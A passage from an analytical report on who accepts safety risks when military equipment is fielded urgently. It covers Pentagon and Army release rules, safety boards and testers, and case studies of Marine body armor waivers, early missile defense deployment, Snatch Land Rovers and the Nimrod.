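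DAU may have the fourth role in mind. A commander who distrusts the drones can leave them in their crates or restrict where airmen charge them. This power fits the commander's separate authority over operational risk, described in the previous section. But it begins only once the equipment is offered, and using it well depends on the program manager's account of the hazards. The commander also can't make the program replace an unsafe battery.

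DAU's account also has some merit as a description of practice. A milestone decision authority would have little reason to ship drones to a command that had decided against them, so a commander's refusal would probably stop the delivery. But if the milestone decision authority thinks the fire risk is too great, the commander's willingness to take it does not authorize fielding.

Confusion about who accepts a risk can mean that nobody does. The milestone decision authority may approve the drones believing that the command accepted the battery fire risk at a briefing, while the command takes them believing that the acquisition side had cleared them. Both would have the briefing slides but no decision about the battery. A sentence in the decision memorandum would prevent this if it named the hazard, stated that the milestone decision authority accepted its risk, and recorded the command's view.

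### How the rule fits the ladder of signers

Using the upper-bound estimate, the drone battery rated as a high risk, so under the normal rules the component acquisition executive would have to accept that risk with the user representative's concurrence.

Urgent programs assign authority differently. The instruction allows delegation to whatever level "promotes expeditious fielding". In the Air Force, the level depends on the program's acquisition category, which in turn depends mainly on cost:

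- For the large programs in categories IB and IC, the service's acquisition executive is the milestone decision authority.
- For categories II and III, the program executive officer may hold the role and may delegate it once more, to "any authorized individual". Nobody may delegate it further.

A few hundred small drones would cost little enough to fall into the lowest category, so a colonel or a mid-level civilian could decide whether to field them, even if their batteries might burn down a barracks. Delegations must be in writing, but the acquisition executive can waive that requirement. A waiver saves very little time and could leave investigators unable to establish who held the authority.

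It is not clear that the urgent rule, Instruction 5000.81, replaces the ladder. The rule doesn't mention the ladder or create an exception to it, and it describes urgent procedures as "highly-tailored versions" of the normal ones. It also tells components to pass on "accepted mishap risks", a phrase from ordinary system safety, which suggests that the usual acceptances are still meant to happen. The instruction that contains the ladder is also newer, dating from November 2020. But the urgent rule sets no upper limit on the risks that a milestone decision authority may accept, and it lets that official approve waivers of regulations.

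The better reading is that both rules apply unless someone with sufficient authority waives the one that reserves high risks for the component acquisition executive. The milestone decision authority decides that the battery need not be fixed before deployment, and the acquisition executive separately accepts the high risk with the user representative's concurrence. If the acquisition executive is also the milestone decision authority, one person can do both. If the milestone decision authority is a colonel, the colonel's memorandum is not enough. Waiving the rule would expand the colonel's own authority, and a general permission to tailor regulations is a weak basis for that.

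Still, the text allows the other reading, and a program manager in a hurry has good reason to prefer it. The readings also give users different powers. The ladder requires a user representative of equal rank to agree, while the urgent rule requires only consultation with a "user community". DAU says that combatant commands, J-8 and the services' requirements staff all represent that community. A program manager could therefore consult all three without hearing from anyone who will sleep near the charger.

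### What rapid acquisition authority can waive

If a law or regulation stands in the way, the milestone decision authority may ask for rapid acquisition authority. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities*, as amended through December 2024, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense can trigger it. One of them must determine in writing that the equipment is urgently needed for one of these reasons:

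- A documented deficiency has caused combat casualties or is likely to.
- A documented deficiency affects a current or anticipated operation and could lead to loss of life or critical mission failure.
- A cyberattack has exposed a deficiency with similarly serious effects.

The Secretary or Deputy then names a senior official, whose goal is to award a contract within 15 days. This official can waive any law or regulation on requirements, research and testing, production and fielding, or contracting after determining in writing that it would unnecessarily impede the acquisition. Spending under each of the three grounds may not exceed $200 million a year. Congress is notified within 15 days after a determination about casualties or cyberattacks, and at least 10 days before a determination on the third ground takes effect. The component still has to find the money, usually by taking it from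 something less urgent.

A 2023 law gives similar powers to the secretaries of the military departments for up to a year, if the Secretary of Defense approves. It does not give them to combatant commanders. Another 2023 provision lets a combatant commander request simplified contracting in certain emergencies, but a senior contracting official uses the authority.

The senior official cannot waive civil or criminal penalties, the laws on spending appropriated money, or the requirements of the section itself. So even with a waiver, the section still requires an operational assessment, and someone must still tell the deployment decision maker about any deficiency in meeting the original requirements.

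The protection may not cover hazards that the original request left out, though. If the squadron's request described range and camera quality but not battery safety, a fire hazard might not count as a failure to meet the original requirements. The decision maker would then depend on the separate safety assessment in Instruction 5000.81, and the senior official can waive that assessment.

The U.S. Code also bars the Pentagon from requiring that a deficiency found in the operational assessment be "the determining factor" in whether to deploy. An official may still refuse to send the drones because of what the assessment found, but the Pentagon can't make that refusal automatic, so a person has to weigh the deficiency against the need each time.

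The senior official could probably waive the ladder of signers too, since it is a regulation that affects fielding. That would settle the conflict better than leaving a colonel to assume that the ladder doesn't apply, because the waiver would be in writing, under a senior official's name. But the waiver would not count as accepting the fire risk, because the official would have found only that a rule was hindering fielding. Someone would still need to decide that the danger was worth imposing.

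### Duties after fielding

The program must carry out a post-deployment assessment. The milestone decision authority decides when, and the operational test director approves the approach for programs under oversight. Operational testers do the assessment in the field if practical; otherwise, the program manager may rely on user feedback. DAU adds that the combatant command must assess the equipment's usefulness within six months of fielding. When a system deploys before operational testing is complete, the director is also entitled to the system's operational records to finish the evaluation.

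Within a year of deployment, the component must appoint an official to analyze what should happen to the equipment. That official considers the equipment's performance, mishap data and long-term need, and recommends disposing of it, keeping it for the current conflict, or moving it into a regular acquisition program. The head of the component must record a decision within four months of receiving the recommendation. If the component keeps the equipment for the current conflict, it must make and document a new decision at least every two years.

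The instruction sets a one-year deadline for appointing the official but none for finishing the analysis. If the Air Force appointed someone in month 12 and the analysis took six months, the decision could come as late as month 22. By then, the squadron that asked for the drones might have gone home, and its replacements would be charging the batteries under a risk acceptance they had no part in. The Department of the Air Force has tried to narrow this gap by requiring each program's support plan to include guidance on continuous monitoring.

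The component head later decides whether the equipment is worth keeping, but the instruction does not require anyone to accept each of the original risks again. The drones could therefore stay in service for years based on the first memorandum. The ordinary rules call for a new acceptance when someone finds a new or greater risk, but a battery that is as dangerous as before would not trigger one.

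Mishap data may be falsely reassuring. Suppose the base's drones use up 200 batteries in the first year without a fire. Even if field use resembled the original test, adding those 200 lifetimes to the first 400 would lower the 95% upper bound on the chance of a fire only to about 0.5%, and the battery would still be a high risk.

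## Safety boards, testers and the Army's release authority

Most people who examine a weapon's dangers cannot keep it from the troops. They report what they find, and an official with authority over the program decides what to do. Under the rules, some reviewers must sign before a trial or fielding can proceed, but someone else can usually go ahead without their signature.

| Reviewer | What it provides | Effect of an objection | Who can still go ahead |
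|---|---|---|---|
| Navy explosives safety board | Recommendations | The program must resolve it or find someone to accept the risk | The acquisition official who may accept that level of risk |
| Air Force munitions safety board | Recommendations to the Chief of Safety, who certifies | Without certification, a new munition may not enter the inventory | The Chief of Safety or, for urgent needs, the operational official who accepts the risk |
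| Army Test and Evaluation Command | Safety findings for trials and for release to troops | Holds up a trial; under 2013 rules, could send a release decision to a higher commander | The head of Army Materiel Command, under the 2013 rules |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Approval of test plans and reports on results | Blocks the test or, in urgent programs under oversight, a finding that equipment is ready | Officials who buy despite a bad report, or who waive testing rules in an urgent case |

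### Boards for weapons that explode

The Navy created its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board in 1967, after fires involving ordnance on the aircraft carriers Oriskany and Forrestal, according to Wikipedia's *Weapon Systems Explosives Safety Review Board*. An investigation had recommended an independent review. NDIA conference slides from 2005 list board members from the fleet, the Naval Safety Center and the Navy's bomb disposal specialists. A representative of Naval Sea Systems Command heads the board. That command also buys ships and weapons, so the board is independent of any one program but not of the buyer.

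The board's role is advisory. According to the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center, one of its member organizations, the board makes recommendations to the head of the relevant systems command or to the program executive (*Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)*).

The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) explains what happens when a program doesn't follow such advice on a weapon that two or more services will use. The services' boards review the weapon together. The program normally sends its safety data at least 45 days before the review, and its manager gets about two hours to present the case. The boards then issue one set of findings, which records any position that only one service holds. Urgent weapons get priority but still need a review before fielding.

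The acquisition officials who may accept a weapon's remaining risk don't need the boards' agreement. If a finding stays unresolved, each board's chair sets out the risk and any limits on use, and the program manager takes the dispute to those officials in the affected services. Suppose the Navy's board objects that a new missile's motor could explode in a shipboard fire. The officials may still accept the risk and field the missile, but a named official must hear the objection and sign the acceptance. The program manager must then document any restrictions, such as a ban on storing the missile below deck. The boards receive a copy.

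The program also pays for the reviewers' labor and travel, so a manager who is short of money has a reason to want a small review. Paying for the review doesn't guarantee a favorable finding.

The Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board has more authority. Under Department of the Air Force (2025) rules, representatives of 14 commands vote, and dissenters may file a minority report. The chair, a colonel or someone more senior from the Air Force Safety Center, votes only to break a tie. The board sends its recommendation to the Chief of Safety. Every new munition needs the Chief's certification before it enters the inventory, even if another service or a foreign government has approved it. The Chief of Safety, but not a program manager, can reject the board's recommendation or later withdraw a certificate.

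This protection depends on the type of equipment. Surveillance drones launched from the ground generally fall outside the board's remit, so it would probably never review the fire-prone batteries at the air base described in the previous section. It would review them if the drones were designed to drop grenades.

In November 2025 the Air Force added a faster route for munitions that are urgently needed but cannot be certified in time. The board's chair signs a memorandum listing the munition's hazards, including those that remain because engineers haven't finished checking the design. Each hazard gets a rate of occurrence, such as once per so many uses. If the munition could endanger an aircraft, specialists outside the board analyze that risk, and an operational official decides whether to accept it. The program manager must pursue full certification within 180 days but need not obtain it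 by then. The guidance was due to lapse on November 13, 2026, unless the Air Force had written it into the permanent instruction.

Even on the urgent route, only the board may assign the probability of a hazard in the munition itself, and a program may use a lower number only if the chair endorses it in writing. The program can take credit for measures elsewhere, such as a procedure for aircrew, but these do not change the board's figure. This keeps an engineer in a hurry from single-handedly rating a bomb fuze's risk too low, which could happen with the drone battery.

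### The Army's testers

The Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) writes two safety documents, the safety release and the safety confirmation. *Safety Verification*, an older ATEC guide for program staff, explains the difference. A safety release covers a trial by soldiers and sets limits on it. A safety confirmation comes later and supports decisions about production and release to troops. It states whether the equipment meets its safety requirements and classifies the remaining hazards. Under the guide, ATEC's commander signs both.

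To get a safety release, a program tells ATEC what the equipment is, who will use it, what training they will get, and what weather and terrain to expect. ATEC may require more tests first, which the program pays for. ATEC can stop a trial by refusing a safety release, but a confirmation has no such direct effect. It is evidence for whoever decides on release, and its value depends on the quality of the work behind it. The five-day document on the British counter-drone system was a confirmation.

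The distinction matters when soldiers who have tried a prototype want to keep it. The safety release covered only the trial, so ATEC's guide calls for a confirmation if the unit is to retain the equipment. If the unit had orders to deploy with it, the U.S. Army's *Type Classification, Materiel Release, Fielding, and Transfer* (2013) also required an urgent materiel release.

That regulation also shows how much an Army tester's objection once counted. For most equipment, the commander of the organization within Army Materiel Command that would maintain it had to decide personally whether to release it, or have a deputy of at least brigadier general's rank do so. Separate offices certified that the equipment was safe, suitable and supportable. If ATEC, the Army's senior logistician or one of those offices objected, and the releasing commander could not resolve the objection, the head of Army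 Materiel Command decided. That general could overrule the testers, but did not run the program and led the people who would have to maintain the equipment.

### What a receiving general signed

The Army could issue a conditional release for equipment that did not meet the standards for a full materiel release. The program had to write a "get-well plan" listing each shortfall with its temporary workaround, repair date and funding status. A general or civilian equivalent in the receiving command had to accept the plan, and the program had three years to reach full release. If the program wanted more time and the receiving command refused, the release authority could revoke the release, which would take the equipment out of use immediately.

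An urgent release required less evidence, certifying only that the equipment met minimum safety requirements, performed well enough to meet the stated need, and could be kept running. It was for troops already deployed or about to deploy, and it covered a specific quantity, place and use. The U.S. Army regulation expressly forbade programs from using it to make up for delays or to get around the normal process.

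Take the brigade that leaves in three weeks with drones whose damaged batteries can catch fire. The steps, which the U.S. Army's *DA PAM 700–142* (2010) sets out in more detail, would have been these:

1. A general in the brigade's chain of command asks for the drones, and Army headquarters validates the need.
2. A safety office in Army Materiel Command summarizes every known hazard and what the program is doing about it, with input from ATEC and the Army's public health center.
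3. The program manager writes to the receiving command, disclosing all known safety and health hazards, limits on operation and support, and restrictions on use.
4. A general or civilian equivalent signs a statement accepting the drones "with all known safety risks and supportability issues".
5. The release authority decides.

The general signed to accept the risk as well as to acknowledge the warning. The 2013 regulation called for a formal risk assessment so that the receiving command could accept any residual safety risk. This may be one source of the belief, described in the previous section, that commanders in the field accept the risks of urgent equipment, since Army commanders did sign for them. A general could stop a release by refusing to sign, but the release authority still had to decide whether to release the equipment once the general had signed. The regulation also did not excuse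 acquisition officials from accepting the same risk under Pentagon-wide rules.

The statement also covered only known hazards, and an urgent release came before some of the tests that would reveal others. After approval, ATEC and the safety and health offices recommended further tests to the program executive, and the Army ran these during fielding if it could spare the equipment. The safety office had to review its assessment at least once a year, and sooner after an accident or a change in design or mission.

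The general who signed would also usually have been some distance from the charger, at division headquarters or higher, because a colonel normally commands a brigade. When the brigade went home and left its drones to the next unit, the Army treated this as a change of ownership and did not require a new release, so the next unit's general did not have to sign anything. A different command that received new drones under the same release did have to supply its own acceptance. Two units could therefore face the same risk of a battery fire when a general had accepted that risk for only one of them.

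### The July 2026 policy and its pilot

The Army kept release authority largely outside the program offices until July 2026, when it gave the decision to the portfolio acquisition executive responsible for each program. It had created six of these posts in January (Edwards 2026, *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy*). The new policy covers all Army programs and replaces the process in Army regulation AR 770-3.

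The new process changes what evidence is required as well as who signs. A program first rates how much risk it can tolerate, considering the urgency, the complexity of the equipment, how many units will receive it and how long it will last. It then picks requirements from a library. McCallum explains that programs used to start with a long checklist and try to remove what they didn't need, but now start with nothing and add what is relevant. That should eliminate duplicate paperwork, but a safety specialist may now need to justify a test that the program once had to justify skipping.

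Finally, the program agrees with its safety, test and support specialists on what evidence the release will need. Doing this early avoids a dispute just before delivery. But some hazards only appear late. For example, an agreement made before anyone has damaged a battery in a hard landing may not call for a test of damaged batteries. Specialists need a way to reopen the agreement, and McCallum does not describe one.

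The Army tried the process on hardware in a six-month pilot that began in the fall of 2025 and involved 26 programs. The Army exempted participants from the existing release policy and compared their timelines, workload and outcomes with those of a control group. According to a photo caption, 14 programs participated, so the other 12 may have been the controls. McCallum calls the pilot "a clear success", citing less administrative work, faster decisions and better relations with the specialists.

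The only figure for time saved comes from Launched Effects, a family of drones that aircraft, vehicles or troops can launch. The program delivered a long-range model at the National Training Center in California in April 2026 and a short-range model to soldiers in Alaska in May. The Army credits the new process with saving more than eight months. That is longer than the pilot lasted, so the figure is probably based on an estimate of how long the old process would have taken. McCallum gives no average for the participants or the controls, so readers can't tell whether Launched Effects was typical.

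McCallum also writes that the pilot preserved the assurance soldiers depend on, but reports no safety outcomes, such as the number of accidents, injuries, hazards discovered after release, or releases refused or restricted. McCallum is the Army's lead for materiel release and so has an interest in the reform's success.

Accident counts alone could not have settled the question anyway. Even if none of the 14 participating programs had a serious accident, the method used for the batteries would give a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/14), or about 19%, on the chance that such a program has one over a similar period. Earlier warning signs would be more informative, such as how many tests the participating programs dropped that the control programs kept, and how often a program overrode a safety specialist.

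### Should the person who delivers also release?

The Army argues that authority should belong to the person accountable for the result. Under the old arrangement, a commander who withheld a release was not accountable for the months soldiers went without the equipment. McCallum writes that some equipment waited months in administrative review, or got stuck without senior leaders knowing. A portfolio executive has to weigh delay, maintenance and safety together.

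There was also a precedent in the 2013 regulation, which already let two program executives, one for training devices and one for chemical and biological defense, release equipment that their own organizations developed. The Army evidently did not consider it unacceptable in principle for one official to both develop and release equipment, although the stakes are lower with training devices than with missiles.

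The objection is that the same executive can accept a serious danger and then find the equipment safe enough to release, and has a strong reason to do so because Hegseth wants executives rated partly on speed. A late drone shows up in this year's figures, while a battery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire may do no harm until the executive has moved to another post.

The hierarchy of officials who sign for risk still applies, and users must still concur, but the acquisition executive at the top belongs to the same delivery organization. The change removes a commander who had no delivery schedule to meet and could hold back a weapon even after the acquisition side had accepted its risks.

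We can't tell from the pilot who is right, because it tested the tailored paperwork and not the transfer of authority. The Army examined the transfer in a separate risk analysis, but McCallum does not give the findings. Faster releases under lighter requirements are not evidence that the official who delivers the equipment should also decide whether to release it. Better evidence may already exist. Under the 2013 regulation, the Army's tracking system held every release approved since April 2000, so analysts could compare accidents and recalls for equipment released by the two program executives with those for similar equipment released by the maintenance commands.

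Based on public information, the Army has a good case for letting one accountable person make routine release decisions, but a much weaker one for giving that person the final say when the testers or the safety office object. The Army could combine its old rule on unresolved objections with the new authority. The portfolio executive would decide unless a safety objection remained, in which case a commander outside the portfolio would decide. Only disputed releases would take longer. McCallum does not say where such objections go now, or whether a receiving general must still accept the known risks of an urgent release. A commander about to receive equipment under the new policy should ask about both.

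### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is further from the pressure to deliver. The president appoints the director, who can report directly to the defense secretary and to Congress. The services' own agencies run most operational tests, but federal law keeps a major program from moving past low-rate production until the director has reported whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable for combat. The report doesn't have to be favorable, so officials may buy a weapon even if the director reports that it failed. The veto described in the previous section gives the director more leverage over urgent programs under oversight.

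In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the fielding of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Salaries for 48 people are a small fraction of that, so most of the saving had to come from elsewhere, such as contractor support. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that so small a staff might be unable to oversee critical programs.

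The director's office exists to check the work of the services' test agencies, which belong to the same services that want the weapons. The charge of redundancy is partly right, because those agencies already collect much of the data. The cut did not repeal the director's legal duties, and the urgent acquisition rules that the Air Force reissued in December 2025 left the director's role unchanged. The office therefore entered 2026 with the same formal role in urgent programs and about half the staff. If the staff can't keep up, either urgent equipment will wait for the director's agreement or the director will have to agree after a less thorough review.

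## Military cases in which responsibility was clear or lost

Rules about who accepts a risk are harder to follow when troops are about to deploy and test results are bad, late or missing. In 2004 a Marine officer signed to accept body armor that testers had told the Marine Corps to reject. Around the same time, the British Army kept patrolling Iraq in a vulnerable vehicle, and no official ever signed a decision to keep using it.

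### Body armor that failed its tests

The Marine Corps needed vests in early 2004 for two rotations of about 25,000 Marines to Iraq. Its new vest, made by Point Blank Body Armor, was replacing a flak jacket that the service considered obsolete. The new vest was meant to stop shrapnel and 9 mm pistol rounds, while separate ceramic plates stopped rifle fire.

An Army laboratory at Natick, Massachusetts, checked samples from each production lot of vests. The contract set a benchmark of 1,525 feet per second, the speed at which testers expect half of the bullets to go through. Earlier lots had averaged 1,620. In December 2003, bullets pierced vests from two lots at speeds below the benchmark, and one got through at under 1,450, a speed at which none should. These figures come from documents described in *The Marines Issued Sub-Standard Body Armor Found to be Flawed*, which Marine Corps Times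 published after an eight-month investigation.

James MacKiewicz, the Natick expert who checked the vests, advised the Marines to reject lot after lot and to accept no more until someone found the cause. The agency that oversees defense contractors agreed. But a private laboratory passed samples from some of the same lots, and the program manager, Lt. Col. Gabriel Patricio, suspected that the Army's test range was at fault. Natick staff compared the two sites and found nothing in their procedures to explain the different results.

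Patricio decided to take the vests. Over ten months he and Point Blank's chief operating officer signed waivers for at least 20 lots, nearly 19,000 vests by the newspaper's count. Patricio had briefed his commander, Brig. Gen. William Catto, who later wrote that he had concurred. Patricio told the newspaper that the decision was his.

The paperwork is among the clearest public examples of risk acceptance. In February 2004 Patricio called the vests "of questionable performance" and the waiver temporary. In November he wrote that he understood and accepted "the increased risk" from weaker protection against 9 mm rounds.

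On May 4, 2005, with the article about to appear, the Marine Corps ordered the recall of 5,277 vests from 11 lots, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report on faulty Marine combat vests prompts recall* (2005). The service disputed the larger figure of 19,000. In the Marine Corps' *Marines insist vests offer designed protection* (2005), officials said that 10,000 of those vests came from lots they had never accepted, 3,000 had passed without a waiver, and almost 1,000 more had passed but needed a waiver as a formality. That leaves about 5,000, close to the number recalled. Officials called the vests a "99.9 percent solution" without giving a test result to support the figure, and said the recall was meant to remove doubts.

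The casualty data are not enough to determine who was right. In a sample of 692 Marines wounded between March 2004 and January 2005, eight were hit on the vest, and fragments penetrated two of the vests. Marine Corps Times could not establish whether any casualty had worn a vest from the disputed lots. The sample also appears to include only the wounded, so it could leave out Marines who died when a vest failed.

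The official audits closest to these waivers did not examine them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Procurement Policy for Body Armor* (2008) covered Army and Marine contracts from 2004 to 2006 but left out acceptance testing, the stage at which Patricio waived the requirements. The Inspector General's later *Ballistic Testing and Product Quality Surveillance for the Interceptor Body Armor* (2011) examined six Point Blank contracts worth $434 million. It found that Army officials had enforced ballistic test requirements inconsistently and sometimes lowered them, according to Fox News' *Report says Army cut corners on body armor tests*.

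Patricio had a reasonable argument that a substandard new vest might still beat an old flak jacket. Army officials credited the new design with 10% more protection against shrapnel, but that figure applied to vests that met the specification. Nobody had found out why some lots were failing, so nobody knew how weak the worst vests were when Patricio accepted the reduced protection. Shooting at waived vests and old jackets side by side would have addressed the choice he faced, but no such test appears in his quoted waivers or the service's defense of them.

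The waivers do well on the first of the opening section's five questions because everyone knew who had decided. Patricio said the authority was his and used it openly, though under today's signing rules a program manager might need a more senior official's signature for a defect that could kill. He also knew the adverse evidence. His freedom to refuse is harder to judge. A colleague recalled that "the schedule was bearing down on us", and the office had rejected moving vests between units as too slow.

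The people exposed to the risk had no say in accepting it. Field commanders were pressing for vests, but Marine Corps Systems Command did not tell them about the waivers, so they could not choose to give the doubtful vests to troops who rarely left the base. The "temporary" waiver had no end date. Patricio promised to address the problem if later tests proved conclusive, then signed for more lots. During the recall, some of the vests were hard to trace because their handwritten labels had smeared.

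A second recall that year involved an acceptance with no such record. Dunham (2005) reported for Reuters that in November the Army and Marine Corps recalled 18,000 more vests after discovering that several lots had entered service about five years earlier despite falling short in their original tests. Officials did not explain why. Six months earlier, Army officials had told Marine Corps Times that none of the Army's vests came from a failed lot. The Sun Journal's *Military body armor vests recalled* (2005) reported that troops also had to check each part of their armor because they might have moved soft inserts from one vest to another. Patricio's waivers may have been a mistake, but they let outsiders identify the lots, the reasons and the man responsible.

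### A missile defense deployed by presidential order

The United States had no defense against long-range missiles in 2002, and its intelligence agencies expected North Korea to develop a missile that could reach American soil. That December, President George W. Bush directed the Pentagon to begin fielding a defense in 2004. The main part of the system would launch interceptors from Alaska and California to collide with warheads in space.

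Prototypes had hit their targets in five of eight attempts, and the latest miss came six days before Bush's announcement. Even if these had been eight independent trials of the finished system, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 25% to 91%. The tests were weaker evidence than that because the prototypes flew on a different booster from the one planned for the silos, and the testers knew a good deal about each target in advance.

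Bush decided to deploy the interceptors. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had already freed the Missile Defense Agency from much of the ordinary acquisition process in January 2002. The published version of Bush's directive describes the threat and presents the first interceptors as a starting point for something better, but it gives no estimate of how likely they were to work. In April 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that the system's effectiveness would be largely unproven when it went on alert. The Missile Defense Agency lowered the first interceptor into its silo in Alaska that July. The interceptor failed to launch in tests in December 2004 and February 2005. An interceptor of the deployed type first hit a target in September 2006.

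The president's order also accepted one form of technical risk, that the defense might not work. A president may reasonably prefer a doubtful defense to none, and voters and Congress can hold the president to that judgment. But the president could accept a stated risk only if someone stated it, and the order set a date but no standard of performance. The order also could not cover ordinary hazards, such as a rocket motor igniting while a crew services it. An official who knew about those hazards still had to accept them.

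On the first of the five questions, Bush plainly had authority over whether and when to deploy, but the order left open who would declare the system good enough to rely on. It is unclear from the public record how much he knew about the gaps in testing. He had more freedom to refuse than any program manager. The public was at risk because leaders might trust the system too much and take chances in a crisis, and Congress came closest to representing it. The directive included a promise of improvements but no date for deciding whether the deployment had been premature.

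### Snatch Land Rovers and a decision nobody made

British troops in southern Iraq faced roadside bombs within weeks of the 2003 invasion. By September they were patrolling in stripped-down Land Rovers with soldiers keeping watch from the top, and a review recommended armored four-wheel-drive vehicles. The Ministry of Defence had one type ready in large numbers, the Snatch Land Rover, which it had used in Northern Ireland, and it sent 180 of them.

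General Sir Mike Jackson, then head of the Army, told the Iraq Inquiry that the Snatch was designed to stop only low-velocity rounds and shrapnel, but that it was better than a completely unprotected vehicle. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) accepted this argument and found the decision to send the vehicles "fully justifiable" as a stopgap, but it criticized what followed.

The evidence against the Snatch grew quickly. Intelligence assessments in September and November 2003 predicted that the bomb threat would grow and change. The first attack with an explosively formed projectile, a charge that fires a slug of metal through armor, came in May 2004. The Snatch's chassis could not carry much extra protection. In February 2005 the ministry's own reviewers called its upgrade program "a belated reaction". A commander planning a routine patrol that spring could choose between the Snatch and the Warrior,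 a much heavier tracked fighting vehicle.

Someone needed to say formally that the Army required a vehicle in between. The Iraq Inquiry collected several accounts of whose job that was:

- The Chief of the Defence Staff's orders told the Chief of Joint Operations to identify shortfalls.
- General Sir John Reith, who held that post until May 2004, said of the preparations for the invasion that the individual services submitted requests and his staff screened them.
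- An instruction of November 2004 expected troops in Iraq to notice most gaps, but a diagram attached to it gave the lead to the joint headquarters.
- In 2015 the ministry said the duty seemed to have fallen on the commander in Iraq, and conceded that there was "no simple answer".

Any user could raise a request, so nobody had to account for a request that was never raised.

Officials wrote repeatedly about replacing or upgrading the Snatch, but in the Inquiry's account they produced no document in which an official accepted the danger of continuing to use it against the new bombs. They drafted a requirement for a replacement in January 2002, before the war. A document from July 2004 described the plans as "beset with unresolved issues", and a strategy written that October still had no one to lead on behalf of the users. In July 2005 an approvals board agreed to upgrade the remaining Snatches,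 but cautioned that it had seen no operational analysis to support a way forward.

Ministers broke the deadlock in 2006. Defence Secretary Des Browne ordered a review of armored vehicles in June. On July 5 Lord Drayson, the procurement minister, asked the Chief of Joint Operations, Lt. Gen. Nicholas Houghton, whether there was a requirement for a medium-weight vehicle. Houghton said yes two days later and submitted the formal request on July 19. The question had gone unresolved for three years before a minister put it to a named officer, who answered it and filed the request within two weeks. The ministry bought 108 vehicles, which it called Mastiffs, and the first four reached Iraq by the end of December.

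At least 37 British soldiers died in Snatch vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to The Courier's *Deadly delay to replace the coffin on wheels*. An earlier order for replacements might not have saved all of them. The figure covers both wars, some bombs could destroy heavier vehicles too, and the Inquiry did not judge individual deaths. The Mastiff was also too big for some patrols, and military advice in 2008 still called the Snatch "mission critical" because it was small and easy to maneuver.

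The Inquiry concluded that the delays "should not have been tolerated". It found no evidence that a shortage of money had directly blocked a new vehicle. It pointed to the Army leadership's preoccupation with a future family of armored vehicles and to an assumption that British troops would soon leave Iraq. It also found that for the first four years there was no clear policy on how much risk to the troops was acceptable or who was responsible for managing it.

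The Snatch shows how a risk can grow without anyone having to sign for it. Officials usually sign when something happens to the equipment, such as a test, a purchase or a delivery, and sending the Snatch to Iraq was an event of that kind. The arrival of a better bomb later made the same vehicle more dangerous, but no one had to sign a form to keep using it. Even the US rule on new or greater hazards might not have helped, because it covers accidents, not attacks.

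Knowledge of the danger and the power to replace the vehicle also lay with different people. Drayson told the Iraq Inquiry that his briefings on taking office in May 2005 did not indicate that the Snatch's protection needed action. He could have demanded a replacement but had heard no call for one, while officers who knew the danger had no personal duty to force a decision. Commanders in Iraq could not supply a better vehicle, but they did have some power to refuse the risk. By late 2005 they were moving people only by air or in convoys guarded by armored vehicles, which hindered the rebuilding of Iraqi security forces.

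A review date would have been a simple remedy. If the officials who sent the Snatch in September 2003 had approved it for six months at a time, someone would have had to renew the decision in the fall of 2004, after the first armor-piercing attacks had been recorded. That person might still have kept the Snatch for lack of anything better, but would have had to explain why in writing, and probably say what the Army was doing to replace it. In November 2007, the ministry adopted a policy that set out who was responsible for protecting deployed forces. The ministry says later versions define more clearly who owns the risk.

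### The Nimrod and its safety case

The history behind the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft goes back to the Falklands War. On April 13, 1982, eleven days after Argentina invaded the islands, the Ministry of Defence asked how quickly engineers could equip the Nimrod for in-flight refueling. A Nimrod with a refueling probe flew on April 27 and connected with a tanker the next day, according to Avro Heritage Museum's *Falklands Crisis 1982 (1)*. The system had clearance for use in flight by April 30, 17 days after the ministry's request.

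According to a Royal Air Force history journal hosted by Old Cranwellians, people working on that spring's urgent aircraft modifications generally cut corners, accepted lower safety standards and sometimes bypassed the chain of command. The Nimrod project did reach the military chiefs, since an archive lists the Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Nimrod Air-to-Air Refuelling Capability* (1982) among the papers they received, but the entry does not show whether anyone accepted a particular danger.

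In a seminar discussion also hosted by Old Cranwellians, Sir Freddie Sowrey recalled that the refueling hose was said to block an escape hatch, and that a Nimrod captain had to persuade his colleagues to accept this, which they did. If the story is right, the crews knew about that hazard and had some chance to object, which they could not do about a fire hazard that nobody had pointed out.

British Aerospace fitted a permanent version of the refueling system in about 1989. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, blames this permanent modification and not the wartime one. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, also identifies two older design flaws, a hot-air duct installed in about 1969 and an extension of the hot-air system in about 1979. The refueling system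 could let fuel overflow and collect near the hot duct. War explains why engineers rushed in 1982, but they then had about seven years to study the modification before the permanent version was fitted. Urgent equipment that works probably gets less scrutiny than a new proposal would, because people already think of it as proven.

The ministry had another chance to find the danger when rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. This document identifies the hazards that could destroy an aircraft and shows how its operators control them. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

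BAE, the project team and QinetiQ all put their names to the safety case, but none of them had properly assessed the most important hazard, a fire caused by the hot-air duct. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The fire hazard was in both categories. The project team had given the task to a fairly junior person and did not read BAE's reports carefully, and it later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

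Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The engineer who rated a battery fire "improbable" because no battery had burned made the same error. The Nimrod also had no refueling system for its first 12 years in service, so those years gave no evidence about the risk of fuel overflowing from one.

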